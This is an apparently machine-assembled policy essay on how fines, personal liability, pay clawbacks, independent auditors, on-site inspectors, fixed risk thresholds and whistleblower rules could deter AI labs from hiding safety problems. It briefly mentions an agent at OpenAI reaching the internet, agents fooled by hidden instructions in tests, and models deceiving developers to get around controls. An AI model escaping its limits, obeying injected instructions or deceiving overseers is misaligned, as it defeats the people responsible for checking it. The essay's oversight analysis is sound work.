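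A fine of 3% of turnover exceeds $200 million once turnover passes about $6.7 billion. But a larger company usually has more to gain from hiding something. Suppose a lab with a turnover of $20 billion expects a new model to add 10% to its revenue. Hiding a test result that would have delayed the launch by a month is worth about $167 million, ignoring costs. The maximum fine is $600 million, so it deters the lab only if the chance of detection is above 28%.

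Federal law could override state rules such as SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, two of the draft's sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require annual outside audits and let the government restrict a model in an emergency. Violating an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state laws. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

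The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

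### If executives choose to conceal

Executives who weigh the gains from concealment against the penalty should respond to a larger fine, preferably one that grows with the company's size. A much heavier penalty for lying than for reporting late would also give executives who have missed a reporting deadline a reason to admit the incident. Under SB 53, failing to report an incident and lying about it carry the same $1 million maximum, so a lab that has missed the deadline risks at most another $1 million for each false statement that nothing happened. Volkswagen's supervisors faced a similar choice in 2014, when the original violation was already so expensive that lying added little to the risk.

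Leniency for companies that report themselves also discourages concealment by reducing the penalty for confessing. But if executives think winning the AI race is worth more than everything their company now owns, perhaps no fine would be large enough to deter them.

Fines can also make the problem worse. Vaughan cites a 1995 review by Grabosky of studies in which punishment reduced compliance. A lab that has paid a $600 million fine may try to recover the money by launching its next model sooner. This is a reason to make executives personally pay part of the fine, since money taken from their bonuses doesn't come out of the budget for safety testing.

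Since 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required a written statement of responsibilities for each top bank executive. If the bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, regulators can fine or ban that executive for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove that the executive knew about the violation. This makes willful blindness riskier, because executives who never asked about a known danger will struggle to show that they took reasonable steps.

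Regulators have used these powers against senior people. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for a computer migration, though nobody accused him of hiding anything. The migration went badly and locked customers out of their accounts.

The case of Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, is closer to concealment and less encouraging, because a personal fine did not make him careful enough about what his bank told its regulator. In 2018 regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. About a year and a half later, he approved a letter that misled the Financial Conduct Authority about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The authority banned him from senior roles in finance, and a tribunal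 upheld the ban in 2025.

One executive's case can't show whether the regime deters others. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most firms reported that the regime had improved behavior. But banks have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the regime began for all of them at once, so there was no comparison group.

Prison is the harshest form of individual liability, but a study cited by Vaughan found that it did not deter white-collar offenders from reoffending. David Weisburd and colleagues followed the offenders for ten and a half years. Their study could not measure how many other people stayed honest because they feared prison.

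Frightened people may also hide more. Volkswagen employees deleted thousands of documents when they expected legal trouble, and lab executives who face personal liability could keep bad news out of writing or blame someone junior. Shifting blame is harder if the regulator receives a statement of responsibilities before anything goes wrong. New York's law will require each large lab to name three contacts, and legislators could amend it to make one of them an executive who answers for the accuracy of the lab's reports.

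### If targets lead employees to conceal

A company can reduce the incentive to conceal problems by reserving the right to take back bonuses. The manager at the pump company stood to gain $200,000 by hiding the test results and to lose $600,000 if caught, so the company had to detect one concealment in three to deter her. If it could also take back the $200,000, detecting one in four would be enough.

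Recovering pay from an employee who conceals a problem helps more when she might leave before anyone finds out. If there is an even chance that she has left by then, recovery lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence from two thirds to two fifths, provided the company can collect from a former employee. An AI lab that pays its staff partly in shares could make collection easier by holding the shares back for several years.

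American stock exchanges have required listed companies to adopt pay-recovery policies since late 2023. When a company corrects its accounts, it must recover any bonuses that executives received over the previous three years because of the error, even if nobody was at fault. The rule covers only executives and only pay tied to financial results, so it would not affect a team lead at an AI lab who withheld a safety test.

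Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2012 that companies that had voluntarily adopted such policies corrected their accounts less often afterwards. Their accounts may have become more accurate, but executives may also have become less willing to admit mistakes. A 2015 experiment by Jonathan Pyzoha at least partly supports the second explanation. Financial executives were less willing to accept a correction when more of their pay was at stake, although a strong auditor reduced this effect.

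Chan and her colleagues found that managers who gave up accounting tricks after their companies adopted policies for taking back pay were more likely to reach their targets by changing real spending, such as by cutting research. A lab should therefore take back pay for hiding a result, not for correcting a report. If it took back bonuses whenever someone revised a safety assessment, staff would soon stop revising them.

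Making a named person responsible for each disclosure could also deter concealment. Boeing's inspectors in South Carolina had a personal duty to the FAA, and they refused to approve an aircraft even as senior managers stood over them. The delegation experiments suggest that executives may leave the signing to someone junior. Requiring the executive who set the launch date to sign as well would make it harder to shift the blame.

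Nelson argues that enforcement based on disclosure helps protect middle managers from individual liability. If so, California and New York have repeated the mistake, because their laws penalize only the company for a bad disclosure. Nelson also complains that American law can no longer connect the actions of different people in a company, for example through conspiracy prosecutions.

At an AI lab, a researcher might soften a test result, a team lead might leave it out of a summary, and an executive might sign the summary, without any of them necessarily committing a crime. If the lab had to keep every version and record who wrote it, an investigator could at least see who removed what.

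These tools make it riskier to hide a missed target, but a lab could also set targets that people can meet honestly. Vaughan proposes that regulators require top executives to match an organization's goals to its resources. Regulators could then hold executives accountable for what their subordinates do, even if no document proves the executives knew. An AI lab might have to show that its testing team has enough people and time before it announces a launch date, or wait at least 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it.

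A fixed waiting period between finishing a model and launching it is easier to enforce than a staffing requirement, because an inspector can check two dates but would have to argue about whether a team had enough staff. It also makes concealment less tempting, because a bad result no longer threatens a launch two days later. The main objection is that a cautious lab would lose ground to its competitors. A legal minimum for every lab would prevent this within one country, but not between countries. Executives could also declare a model finished earlier and keep working on it, so the law would have to restart the waiting period after any substantial change.

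Labs can also use evaluators whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence for this approach. Factories there normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their measurements. These independent auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and their factories cut pollution.

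Auditors of AI labs have the same conflict of interest, although judging whether a model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke. Under the White House accord, each lab hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to keep a client worth millions has a reason to be lenient, especially when results are ambiguous. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by having the government license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest, according to PolicyRisk. To copy Gujarat more closely, the government would also have to assign the auditors and pay them from a shared fund.

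### If nobody sees a violation

People who wrongly think they are complying need someone to tell them. Vaughan's 1998 paper contains several proposals for this, some taken from the legal scholar Christopher Stone's 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*. She suggests that regulators visit often and rely mainly on persuasion, keeping penalties in reserve. Stone wanted courts to "mend the information net" as part of settlements with companies. Courts could require better systems for passing on information, install government inspectors, and protect whistleblowers. He also wanted to change who sits on company boards and what directors have to do.

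Vaughan presents these as untested ideas for debate. The randomized inspections in California give some support for visits, because injuries fell at the inspected workplaces. But those visits were occasional, and a missing safety guard is easier to spot than a misleading risk assessment.

An inspector based at an AI lab could attend launch meetings and read incident reports as they came in. Vaughan argues that outsiders may notice what insiders take for granted. At OpenAI, someone from outside the team might have asked in May why an agent had reached the internet and who else knew. Vaughan concedes that frequent visits may lead some employees to hide violations more carefully. An inspector is therefore more useful against normalization than against people who know they are breaking the law.

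Inspectors can come to share the company's outlook as well. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the staff. Its inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate a large hole in the reactor's lid, which workers discovered during repairs in 2002. The inspectors had not recognized the danger. Their presence also hadn't stopped employees from lying to the commission, which the plant's owner later admitted had happened.

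Rotating inspectors may be harder at AI labs because few people can judge the most capable models, and many of them work for a lab or might want to. An inspector who hopes to work for the lab they inspect has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Barring inspectors from joining a lab for two years after they inspect it would help, but it would also make inspectors harder to recruit.

Fixed written thresholds can slow the drift in acceptable risk that Vaughan found at NASA. Suppose hidden instructions fool a lab's agent in 2% of tests. If the lab launches it without trouble, 3% may seem acceptable for the next model, then 4%. A rule written in advance that no agent may launch above 2% prevents the last model's failure rate from becoming the baseline. SB 53 requires labs to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lets them choose those thresholds. A lab can change them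 if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

This is useful because a lab that loosens its standards has to do so in public. But the state can fine a lab for breaking its own framework, which also gives the lab a reason to write a vague one. An outside body could set the most important thresholds instead. It should also decide on any exceptions, because NASA's engineers and managers kept approving departures from a clear standard for the O-rings. A precise threshold would still tempt people who narrowly miss it, like the students who were one word short.

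Near misses need outside review because a team that has escaped harm several times is badly placed to judge the danger. Current laws in California and New York leave out most near misses. In both states, a lab generally has to report an incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent that reached the internet in May apparently hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it fit this exception, and OpenAI's own staff would have decided whether it did.

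New York's wording is better in one respect. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72 hours can also begin when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A lab could therefore break New York's law because one team had the facts and didn't grasp what they meant. The threat of a fine wouldn't influence that team, but it would give executives a reason, though a fairly weak one at $1 million, to make sure such facts reach someone who understands them.

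Protected reporting is the only one of these tools that California has already adopted in some detail. SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

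Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. Warnings then reach the top without passing through middle managers who might soften them, and directors have a harder time claiming they didn't know about them.

SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee in Korbak's position could not rely on it for a conversation with METR. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk notes. A reporting channel also does not help employees who see nothing to report. New employees are the most likely to be surprised by a practice, so a lab could ask each of them after three months what they had found strange and send the answers to its outside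 auditor.

Reporting also works best when people don't fear punishment for what they reveal, which conflicts with holding individuals liable. American aviation compromises by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system. The FAA generally waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it promptly, but not for deliberate violations or crimes. An AI lab would find it hard to tell inadvertent violations from deliberate ones. An engineer who leaves a failed test out of a report because the whole team has always done so has acted deliberately, but may sincerely think it was allowed.
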